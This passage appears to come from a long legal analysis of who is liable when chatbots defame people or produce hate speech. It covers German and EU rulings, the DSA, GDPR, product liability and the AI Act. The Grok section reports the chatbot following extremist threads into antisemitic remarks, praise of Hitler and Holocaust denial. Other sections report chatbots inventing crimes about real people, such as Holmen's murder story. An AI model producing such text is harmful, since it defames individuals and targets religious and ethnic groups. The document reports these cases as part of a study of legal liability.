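Grünecker's lawyers prefer the Berlin approach. They argue that treating every generated response as the provider's statement could greatly expand liability and encourage companies to restrict their products too much. Search engines have always sorted and processed information automatically, and it is not obvious that writing the result in full sentences should change who is liable for it. The lawyers would rather companies investigate complaints and manage risks than be liable as publishers.

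Google had made a similar argument at the hearing, warning that such liability would make AI in search impossible. The court replied that Google had given neither details nor evidence to support this, and that the overview was an additional function people could search without. That was enough to reject the argument in this case, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. In full proceedings, Google could submit figures on error rates and the cost of checking.

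The remedy is also milder than the word "liability" implies. Google had to pay most of the legal costs and must prevent a repetition, but it owes the publishers no damages unless they prove fault in another case. Preventing a repetition is the hard part for a company that produces billions of answers, because German courts generally extend an order to later statements that are the same in substance, and a model may express the same accusation in countless ways. LG München I held that a change in Google's text did not by itself end the danger, since nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the old claims again. A cautious company might block the subject altogether, as OpenAI apparently did with Brian Hood's name.

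According to heise, Google has reduced its overviews on sensitive topics such as medicine and finance, in some cases to less than one per cent. So it can control the risk by topic, but readers then get fewer summaries on subjects where a good one would help them most.

The criticism is weak for the invented connections. Software that compared the overview with the cited article would have detected that the article did not mention the publishers, and a company that cannot run such a check should perhaps not answer questions about scams. The criticism is much stronger for complaints that customers really had made. Google cannot find out whether a customer's magazine arrived, and if it must prove every complaint it summarises, its safest course is to leave complaints out. Even people asking about a shop that is a scam would then get no useful summary.

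## What do EU laws on platforms, data, products and AI add?

The EU has no shared defamation law, so the judges in Munich and Hamburg applied German law, and judges in Madrid or Warsaw would apply their own countries' law. Four EU laws also bear on a case like Dr. Vale's, but only the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her much of a claim for damages. It gives people rights over information about themselves. The Digital Services Act exempts platforms from liability for some content. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, and the AI Act regulates AI systems directly.

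### The hosting exemption

The hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act covers "the storage of information provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user, in the wording reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022). The company loses the exemption if it knows that the information is illegal and does not remove it quickly. In a claim for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowledge.

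The Munich judges refused Google this exemption for its overviews, and the law's recitals (its opening explanatory notes) support that decision. Under Recital 18, in the text from the Council of the EU, the exemption does not apply to information that the service itself provides, "including where the information has been developed under the editorial responsibility of that provider". The word "including" makes editorial responsibility an example rather than a condition, which weakens any argument by OpenAI that it qualifies because no editor is responsible for what ChatGPT writes. A company has a better argument when a user asks for a summary of a pasted document, because the recital allows "merely technical and automatic processing" of what users supply. That might cover a faithful summary of the user's own text, but it would not cover a summary that adds an invented conviction.

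If the user copies the answer onto a social network, the network is storing information that a user provided, even though a model wrote the words. It therefore keeps the exemption until it learns of the falsehood, for instance through a notice from Dr. Vale that is precise enough for a diligent company to recognise the problem. Knowing that people post AI-written lies in general is not enough. The network's position is weaker if its own chatbot does the posting, as Grok does on X, because Article 6 withdraws the exemption when a user acts under the service's "authority or control". No court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's account counts as such a user.

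A company that loses the exemption is not automatically liable, because the Act leaves other laws, mostly national ones, to determine when a company must pay. Even if a platform keeps the exemption, a court can order it to remove the post.

Dr. Vale probably could not sue over the post's content under the Digital Services Act. Article 54 lets users of a service claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act, but the Act's duties concern matters such as handling notices and explaining removals, and none requires statements about people to be true. She might have a claim if a platform gave her no working way to report the post and she lost patients as a result.

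### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 designated services. ChatGPT appears to be the only stand-alone chatbot among them. Google's AI Overviews and Grok were already part of designated services, Google Search and X respectively. The Commission has opened proceedings over Grok.

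A designated company must assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and before launching a feature likely to affect those risks seriously. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as private life and non-discrimination. The company must take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it finds, for example by testing and adapting its algorithms, and pay independent auditors to check its compliance. Fines can reach 6% of annual global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

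On a natural reading, a company whose chatbot regularly falsely accuses little-known people of crimes would have to identify and reduce that risk. But the duties concern patterns, so a company could comply fully and still defame Dr. Vale. One measure the Act suggests, prominently marking convincing fakes, covers images, audio and video but not text.

The assessments may help claimants indirectly. Companies must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and publish reports on their assessments, although they may remove confidential passages. A claimant trying to prove that a company knew its model was unreliable about criminal records, for example, could find an admission in the company's report.

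The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine does not establish that it qualifies for a liability exemption. OpenAI could argue that it does, because the Act defines a search engine as a type of intermediary service and the exemptions exist for intermediaries. But under the recitals, search engines benefit only to the extent that they transmit or store other people's information, and a company that offers several services has to qualify separately for each one.

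It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. EMARKETER reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT because it responds to users' questions, "including by searching the web". The Act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT does not do this when the model answers from its training alone, and it then has no source to keep it from inventing a conviction. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to stay open until the Commission's supervision is under way.

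### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the duty to be accurate

The GDPR applies to any company that acts as a "controller", meaning that it decides why and how to process information about living people. Article 5 requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can demand that a controller correct data about them and, in some circumstances, erase it. They can also complain to a data protection authority or sue for compensation. Companies do not have these rights, so the Munich publishers could not have used them.

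Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years. This was false, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and number of sons. On 20 March 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data and suggested a fine.

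Holmen would have had trouble suing for defamation, because he asked the question himself and the complaint identifies nobody else who received the answer. The GDPR has no publication requirement, so a controller breaches the accuracy principle by processing false information about someone even if only that person sees it.

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's output may not accurately reflect real people, and noyb treats the warning as an admission that the product cannot comply with the law. An authority is likely to read the duty less strictly, given the words "every reasonable step", but the warning still gives OpenAI little defence. In May 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities took the view that telling users about possible errors is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that the task force's views are preliminary. They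 nonetheless differ sharply from Judge Cason's reasoning in *Walters*, where similar warnings helped OpenAI win.

It is harder to say what OpenAI would have to correct. Holmen committed no such crimes, so the training text presumably contains no report of them, and there may be no false sentence to delete. OpenAI may also be unable to find the true sentences about him. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint by someone who wanted a copy of any personal data OpenAI had used for training. OpenAI replied that it has no index, like a search engine's, for finding data about a particular person. It could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, but that would miss other mentions. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. For Holmen, such filtering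 might be counterproductive, because the model's output about him would then rest on fewer true facts and more guesswork.

OpenAI can more easily change the output. It could train the model on correct answers about Holmen, as noyb asks, though it could hardly guarantee that no wording of the question would produce the false murder story again. It could also block his name, as it apparently did with Brian Hood's, but that would suppress true statements too. noyb accepts that ChatGPT is now less likely to repeat the story because it can search the web.

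In late November 2026, noyb still listed its complaint as pending, twenty months after filing it. Ireland's authority normally leads cases against companies whose main EU base is there, and noyb tried to avoid it by complaining only about OpenAI's American company. It argued that OpenAI's small Dublin office mostly does sales and has no real control over the model. The attempt seems to have failed, since noyb (2025) recorded in an entry of 30 June that the Irish authority was now in charge.

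A data protection authority can fine a company up to 4% of its global turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, but it can't award Holmen compensation. He would have to sue for that under Article 82 of the GDPR, which is unusually favourable to claimants. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, although a claimant must prove some actual damage. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein*, later that year, it held that courts must presume the controller's fault unless the controller disproves it. If Dr. Vale practised in Munich, she could get an injunction under German law and claim damages under the GDPR without having to prove negligence.

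### How far does Russmedia reach?

The most important recent ruling on false statements under the GDPR concerned an advertisement posted by a person, not an AI system. On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person used Publi24, a Romanian classified site owned by Russmedia, to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, an appeal court found for Russmedia because it was merely a host, and a third court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

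On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement even though a user had placed it, according to the Court's press release, *Data protection* (2025). Before publication, a marketplace like Publi24 must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, it must refuse the advertisement unless another exception applies. Russmedia could not avoid these duties by relying on the hosting exemption, which was then in the e-Commerce Directive.

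Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that claims about the woman's sex life were sensitive personal data whether or not they were true. This may be the most useful point for AI text. An AI company will struggle to argue that the murder claims about Holmen are not data about him just because they are false.

The Court's test for a controller also fits a chatbot company more easily than it fitted Russmedia. A controller is anyone who influences the processing of personal data for its own purposes and so helps to determine why and how it happens. A company that trains a model and sells access to its answers cannot argue, as Russmedia could about the advertisement, that a stranger wrote the text. The ruling on the hosting exemption matters less to such a company, which already had a weak claim to the exemption, than to a social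 network on which users post chatbot text, because the network may now have to look for sensitive data before anyone complains.

The duty to check in advance is hard to apply to chatbots. It concerned sensitive data, which includes health, sex life, religion and political opinions but not criminal convictions, whose use is restricted by another article of the GDPR. The ruling's terms would therefore cover a false statement that Dr. Vale has HIV, but not the false fraud conviction. Taken literally, the duty could also stop a chatbot from naming a minister's political party without consent. The GDPR has an exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but the company would have to be able to show that it covered each answer.

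A court could avoid such results, because the Court of Justice said that the right measures depend on the context and the risks. Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, examines ways to confine the ruling, such as to marketplaces or especially harmful content, and finds none of them entirely convincing alone. The Court's reasoning did not really depend on the text being an advertisement. Two arguments seem more promising for AI companies. First, the Court discussed privacy but not freedom of expression, which leaves room to argue for users' right to information in a later case. Second, it has struck a more careful balance in search engine cases, and a company whose chatbot searches the web will probably ask for the same treatment.

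The Digital Services Act has also replaced the part of the e-Commerce Directive that the Court interpreted. The directive did not apply to questions of data protection law, whereas the Act applies "without prejudice" to that law. Woods thinks it is unclear whether the change of wording matters, and Keller is wary of relying on it.

### Is a chatbot that defames people a defective product?

Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Software is a product even when it runs in the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. If the health-information company built its chatbot on a developer's defective model, both companies could be liable.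 The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. An older chatbot remains under the 1985 directive unless its maker substantially modifies it. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a substantial modification.

The directive does not cover harm to Dr. Vale's reputation. It compensates only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Dr. Vale's cancelled appointment is pure economic loss, as are the contracts that Wolf River says it lost. As a company, Wolf River could not claim under the directive anyway.

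Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. If Holmen had developed depression that needed treatment, he could perhaps claim for the illness and for income he lost because of it, but he could not claim for income he lost because an employer believed the story.

He would also have to overcome recital 13, which states that information is not a product and gives the contents of media files and e-books as examples. The Court of Justice had reached a similar result under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

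OpenAI would compare ChatGPT's answer to the column. Holmen could reply that the defect lies in the software and that the false text is only how the defect caused harm. According to the recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". His argument seems stronger, because nothing was wrong with the newspaper as an object, whereas a program that invents murders in reply to a simple question is malfunctioning in some sense. But a judge could also regard occasional invention as normal for language models and ask whether people are entitled to expect anything safer. Even if Holmen won that point, the directive would cover his illness but not the damage to his reputation.

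### The AI Act and the directive that never passed

The AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A health-information company that offers a chatbot under its own brand would normally be the provider of the chatbot, while the model's developer is the provider of the model itself. A patient who asks the chatbot about Dr. Vale at home is neither a provider nor a deployer, because that use is personal.

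The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated output so that software can detect it. A 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market a few more months to comply with the marking duty. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that a machine wrote it. This disclosure duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that relies on this exception becomes easier to sue for defamation, because it can hardly deny afterwards that it was responsible for the words.

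None of these duties requires the text to be true. The Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, but a general chatbot is usually not one of them. A company might cite the required label as a disclaimer, although the Munich judges were not persuaded by the argument that users know not to trust AI.

The Act also gives victims no right to damages. Dr. Vale could complain to a national authority, which can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its global turnover for breaching the transparency duties, but she would receive none of the money. In Germany, someone who breaks a law meant to protect others may owe them damages under section 823. That rule would probably not help her, since a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine mainly protects the users.

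In September 2022 the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Claimants would still have had to prove fault under national law, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the kind of damage at issue, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's output, provided this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

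That presumption would have helped Dr. Vale. Even if she proves that the developer carelessly failed to test how its model answers questions about criminal records, she must still show that proper testing would have prevented this particular sentence. With a language model, that may be impossible. Under the proposal, the company would have had to show that testing would have made no difference. The disclosure rule would have helped her less, because it did not cover ordinary chatbots.

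The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. National law therefore still decides what a claimant must prove about fault and causation, except where the GDPR applies. It also decides which country's law governs the case, because the EU regulation that settles this for most other civil wrongs excludes defamation.

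## Who answers for hateful text that nobody meant?

A company can often be liable for defamation if it was merely careless, but most hate speech laws are criminal statutes that punish people who intend to stir up hatred or knowingly risk doing so. If the health-information company's chatbot answers an innocent question about a religious group with a paragraph of abuse, a prosecutor may find nobody who had that intent or knowledge.

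### What the laws require

Hateful text would usually not be a crime in the United States. The First Amendment protects most hateful opinion unless it falls into a narrower category such as incitement or threats. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, spoke at a filmed rally about possible "revengeance" against the government, and an Ohio court convicted him of advocating violence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), holding that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

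Under *Counterman v. Colorado*, recklessness is enough for threats. Justice Kagan explained that incitement requires a more culpable state of mind because it is so close to ordinary political dissent.

Many other democracies do punish hateful opinion.

| Law | What it covers | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| US: incitement | Advocacy likely to produce imminent lawless action | Intent to produce that action |
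| US: true threats | Serious expressions of intent to commit violence | At least recklessness about the threatening character |
| EU Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA | Publicly inciting violence or hatred against a racial, religious or ethnic group; some genocide denial | Intent |
| Germany: Criminal Code, section 130 | Inciting hatred in a way that could disturb public peace; denying Nazi genocide | Intent, including accepting a result one thinks possible |
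| France: press law of 1881, articles 24 and 24 bis | Publicly provoking hatred, discrimination or violence; contesting Nazi crimes against humanity | Intent, which courts often infer from the words |
| UK: Public Order Act 1986, Part III | Threatening, abusive or insulting words meant or likely to stir up racial hatred | Intent, or in some cases awareness or reason to suspect that the words are abusive |
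| Canada: Criminal Code, section 319(2) | Publicly promoting hatred against an identifiable group | "Wilfully" |
| Australia: Racial Discrimination Act, section 18C (civil) | Public acts reasonably likely to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate people because of race | No intent to cause that effect, but race must be a reason for the act |

The Framework Decision does not itself punish anyone. It obliges EU countries to have such offences, and each country writes its own.

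Canadian courts set a demanding standard for proving that someone wilfully promoted hatred. James Keegstra, an Alberta schoolteacher, taught his pupils that Jews had invented the Holocaust to gain sympathy. In his 1990 case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that people promote hatred "wilfully" only if they want to promote it or foresee that their words are practically certain to do so.

The British Act comes closest to a negligence rule. Someone who publishes abusive written material that is likely to stir up racial hatred can be guilty without intending to do so. To avoid guilt, the publisher must prove that it did not know what the material said and had no reason to suspect that it was abusive. An AI company could truthfully say that nobody had read the text. But it knows that its models sometimes write abuse, and a court would have to decide whether that gave it reason to suspect a particular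 answer. This offence covers hatred against Jews and Sikhs, whom English courts treat as ethnic groups. For other religious groups, a separate part of the Act requires threatening words and intent to stir up hatred.

In February 2025, Australia lowered the standard of intent for a related set of federal offences, those of urging violence against a group. Previously, the offender had to intend that violence would follow. Recklessness about that is now enough, although the urging itself must still be intentional. In January 2026, the Australian government dropped a proposed offence of promoting racial hatred because it lacked support in the Senate. Canada's government introduced a bill in September 2025 that defined hatred and added an offence of promoting it by displaying certain symbols, but the new offence also used the word "wilfully".

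### Where the criminal offences fail

Germany defines intent broadly, but even its definition covers the chatbot's paragraph about the religious group only if somebody thought such text might appear and accepted that risk. A developer who trained the model to refuse such output can credibly deny having accepted it.

Company liability does not cover unintended hateful text either. The Framework Decision requires EU countries to hold a company liable if a senior person commits the offence for its benefit, or if a senior person's poor supervision allows someone under the company's authority to do so. Both grounds require a human offender. A court could examine how well managers had supervised an employee who typed the paragraph with intent. But when a model generates the same words, nobody under the company's authority has committed an offence, so the quality of supervision is irrelevant.

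Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal posts. When a platform judges whether a bot's post is illegal, it must consider the state of mind of the person it may assume controls the bot. This is a sensible way to decide whose intent matters, but that person may not have intended the post. In that case, the platform may have to conclude that the post was not criminal, even though the same words would be if a human racist had written them.

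### Laws that do not require intent

Section 18C avoids most of this difficulty because it is a civil rule about likely effects. A court asks how a reasonable member of the group would react, and the speaker's good intentions matter only under an exemption, such as the one for fair comment made in good faith. In *Toben v Jones* (2003), Australia's Federal Court upheld an order that Fredrick Toben remove Holocaust denial from his website.

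However, the person must also have acted because of race, which makes a claim about a chatbot harder. In *Silberberg v Builders Collective of Australia* (2007), an internet forum had left a user's antisemitic posts online. The judge thought that knowingly leaving such posts up could break the law, but found for the forum because its inaction might have come from inattention. An AI company could likewise argue that it sends out answers because users ask questions, whatever the subject. A claimant would reply that the text itself is about race and the company published it. A judge accepted a similar argument in *Clarke v Nationwide News* (2012), but there the newspaper's staff had read and approved the readers' comments. *Silberberg* is probably the closer match, at least until somebody complains and the company does nothing.

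Canadian provinces have similar civil rules. In *Saskatchewan v Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of a ban on publications that expose a group to hatred, and ruled that the publisher's intent is irrelevant.

Some courts can also act against the text without convicting a speaker. Section 320.1 of Canada's Criminal Code lets a judge order the deletion of hate propaganda from a computer system. Deletion works well for a social network post but does much less about a model that can write a similar paragraph for the next user. Regulators can address that problem better, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content in general.

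A company can also become liable by leaving hateful text online. Julien Sanchez, a French politician, was standing for parliament in 2011 when other people wrote hostile comments about Muslims on his public Facebook page. French courts fined him for incitement because he had not promptly deleted them. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction in *Sanchez v. France* (2023). It had earlier allowed Estonia to hold a news site, Delfi, liable for hateful comments that stayed up for six weeks. Once someone at the company has read the text and can remove it, the prosecutor no longer needs to prove that anyone intended it when it was written. But this rule does not cover a private answer that only one user saw.

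### Grok's posts in 2025

The best-known hateful AI text came from Grok, whose public replies on X reach far more people than a private chat. In an earlier case, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its 2016 launch because users had led it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages.

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed the published instructions that Grok receives with each question. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In the published sentence, xAI added that such claims should be well substantiated.

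On 8 July, an apparent troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, and added the antisemitic catchphrase "every damn time". When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. When asked why, it described rounding people up, taking away their rights and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

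That evening xAI froze the account, although people could still use Grok privately. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement posted on the account, which promised to remove the posts and to block hate speech before Grok published it. Elon Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a fuller explanation, which Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, describes. The company blamed an update that was live for 16 hours and made Grok draw on users' existing posts, including extremist ones. It listed the instructions at fault. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. According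 to xAI, Grok therefore followed the earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused.

This explanation is plausible for the leading question about Hitler. It fits the remark about surnames less clearly, because the Steinberg post insulted dead children, not Jews, although other posts in the thread may have encouraged the remark. The instructions xAI blamed also differ from the published sentence about political incorrectness, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

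In May 2025, Grok described itself as "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. On 17 November, a user asked it to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi, The JC (2025) reports. Grok answered in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus and not for mass executions. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, an AFP report, found the post still online two days later, with a million views. Grok's account then posted that the reply was wrong and had been deleted, and gave evidence of the murders. X itself added no explanation, according to the Associated Press.

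### What governments did about Grok

Turkey acted first, when a criminal court in Ankara blocked access to about 50 of Grok's posts on 9 July 2025 (Global Voices, *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*, 2025). *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (Reuters, 2025) reports that the posts allegedly insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values, and that Ankara's chief prosecutor also opened an investigation. In September another court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, citing national security and public order (Nazli, *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*, 2025). X had not carried out that order when Bianet reported on it, and nobody at xAI appears to have been prosecuted.

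A blocking order doesn't require a finding about anyone's intent, so it is easy to use against machine-written text. But the Turkish orders are a poor model for hate speech law because they mainly protected a serving president and a deceased former president from insult.

Poland's digital affairs minister said in July 2025 that he would report xAI to the European Commission over what Maginative describes as offensive comments about Polish politicians. Such comments are closer to defamation than to group hatred. The complaint does not seem to have led to a separate decision.

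The European Commission called some of Grok's output "appalling" in November 2025, and on 26 January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of illegal content. Hate speech would fit that description, but the Commission's only examples in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) are sexual images. Users had made Grok produce huge numbers of these that winter from photographs of real people, including children. The Commission had also fined X €120 million in December 2025, for matters such as misleading verification badges and not for anything Grok wrote.

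The investigation was still pending on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. Her study is about the sexual images, but if the Commission agrees with her that X had to include Grok, X will also have to assess the risk of hateful text.

France is the only country known to be treating Grok's text as a possible hate speech crime. Several ministers reported the Auschwitz post to the Paris prosecutor as "manifestly illicit", and two rights groups, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and SOS Racisme, filed a criminal complaint. Prosecutors added the post to an inquiry into X's algorithms that they had opened in January 2025. They widened the inquiry to include sexual deepfakes in January 2026 and searched X's Paris office in February. Musk and X's former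 chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not attend voluntary interviews on 20 April. X denies wrongdoing and called the search "politicized", according to *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026).

On 6 May 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent judges in charge. Most of the listed offences concern child abuse images, sexual deepfakes or data. Only one, contesting crimes against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok", concerns hateful text. The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. According to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), a senior Paris prosecutor, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for that step against Musk in late August, in a forthcoming book. The judges do not appear to have taken that step by December.

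The Holocaust denial charge will be difficult to prove. The word "facilitated" implies that someone committed the offence through Grok, but the prosecutor did not say who. French law generally exempts companies from criminal liability for press offences, so the charge may depend on finding a responsible individual. That is unlikely to be Yaccarino, who resigned on 9 July 2025, four months before the Auschwitz post. The remaining possibilities are Musk or someone more junior whom the prosecutor has not named.

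Prosecutors say experts told them that safeguards could have prevented such output, Reuters (2026) reports. That would be good evidence of carelessness, but the offence requires intent. Quartz (2026) describes an allegation more useful to prosecutors, that Musk and X knew people were using Grok to produce and spread Holocaust denial. The post's million views are also more useful to them. The Auschwitz Memorial had criticised the post publicly on X, and if someone with the power to delete it knew about it and waited, their position would resemble Sanchez's. French press law has rules that can make the person in charge of an online publication liable for its contents, but no court has yet decided who that person is when a platform's own chatbot writes the post.

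Evidence about who knew what is probably in the United States. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Euronews (2026), the US Justice Department has refused to help with the inquiry, which it regards as an attempt to interfere with a company that the First Amendment protects.

### Can it be reckless to make a chatbot less restrained?

Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and taking it without a good reason. The case against xAI over the July posts relies on what the company already knew. In May 2025, Grok's answers to questions about baseball and taxes mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to stop employees from making such changes without review. So by July the company knew that a small edit could produce racial content in public. Either the new review failed to stop the July update,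 or the update bypassed it.

xAI could also have foreseen where a less restrained Grok would find its material. Musk had asked X users in June for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. The replies included the claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid vaccines killed millions. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence of instructions can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

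In xAI's favour, politically incorrect opinion is mostly lawful, and wanting a chatbot that lectures people less is a good reason to change its instructions. In the published sentence, xAI asked for claims backed by evidence. If the company is right that outdated code caused the July posts, they resulted from a mistake rather than a decision to accept the danger. Recklessness normally requires a real person to have been aware of the risk, and the person who made the update may have expected only ruder jokes. xAI also froze the account the same day.

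Much depends on what happened before the release. If an engineer tested the new instructions on posts by people with Jewish surnames, saw abusive replies and released the instructions anyway, that would be reckless. In Germany it might even count as intent, because the engineer foresaw the result and accepted it. If nobody ran such a test, the failure looks more like negligence, unless the company deliberately avoided finding out. On the public evidence, the July incident seems better described as negligence. The company would find it harder to make the same excuse if it loosened the instructions again in the same way.

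Proving recklessness might not lead to a conviction. In the United States, praise for Hitler is protected opinion when a person writes it. None of the reported posts urged imminent violence, and the answer about camps threatened no particular person. Canada's offence requires the defendant to be nearly certain of the result. Recklessness would matter more in England and Wales, where prosecutors can rely on the likely effect of racially abusive words if the defendant knew they might be abusive.

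### Why the people attacked usually cannot sue

Unlike Dr. Vale, an individual believer ordinarily has no defamation claim over the chatbot's paragraph, because it is about the whole religion. If each of a hundred million followers could sue, a harsh but honest criticism of a religion could ruin whoever published it.

Legislators therefore mostly left group hatred to prosecutors, who have to prove intent. In England and Wales, a private person cannot prosecute for stirring up racial hatred without the Attorney General's consent. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the US Supreme Court allowed states to punish group libel, upholding a conviction for a racist leaflet about Black people. The Court has never formally overruled that decision, but its later free speech rulings make it doubtful that the decision would survive. The case concerned a criminal law and gave the people insulted no right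 to sue.

The harm from a hateful answer is spread over many people, and often none of them has a legal claim they can enforce. A company whose AI defames a business risks paying for losses like Wolf River's cancelled contracts, but it faces no comparable claim over a hateful paragraph about a religious group.

Some countries let people take legal action over hateful text that doesn't name them. French law allows established anti-racism associations to join a prosecution for certain hate speech offences and claim damages, so groups like SOS Racisme can take part in the Grok case. In Australia, a member of the targeted group can complain under section 18C, as Jeremy Jones, a Jewish community leader, did against Toben.

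German law allows a narrower but strong claim over Holocaust denial. In a 1979 case, a man whose Jewish grandfather had died at Auschwitz sued a neighbour who displayed posters calling the murder of the Jews a Zionist swindle. The Federal Court of Justice held that denying the murders violates the personality right of every person of Jewish descent living in Germany. Since a German order to stop requires no fault, such a person could probably get one against xAI if Grok published the Auschwitz claim there, on the reasoning that won Campact its order in Hamburg, though nobody appears to have tried. The ruling rests on the history of the Holocaust, so it would not help the religious group abused by the health company's chatbot unless the abuse included Holocaust denial.

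## When is the person who prompted the text, or the business that passed it on, liable?

When a court requires proof of intent or carelessness, that is usually easier to prove against the people who handled AI-written text than against the company that trained the model. Someone who posts a chatbot's answer has seen the words and chosen to spread them, whereas a user who only asked a question has not spread anything. A business that offers a chatbot to its customers decided to run the software without choosing the wording of its answers.

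### Users who only ask

Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit and received a fictitious accusation against Mark Walters, as Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. Under defamation law, Riehl was a reader of the accusation, and reading a libel does not make a person liable.

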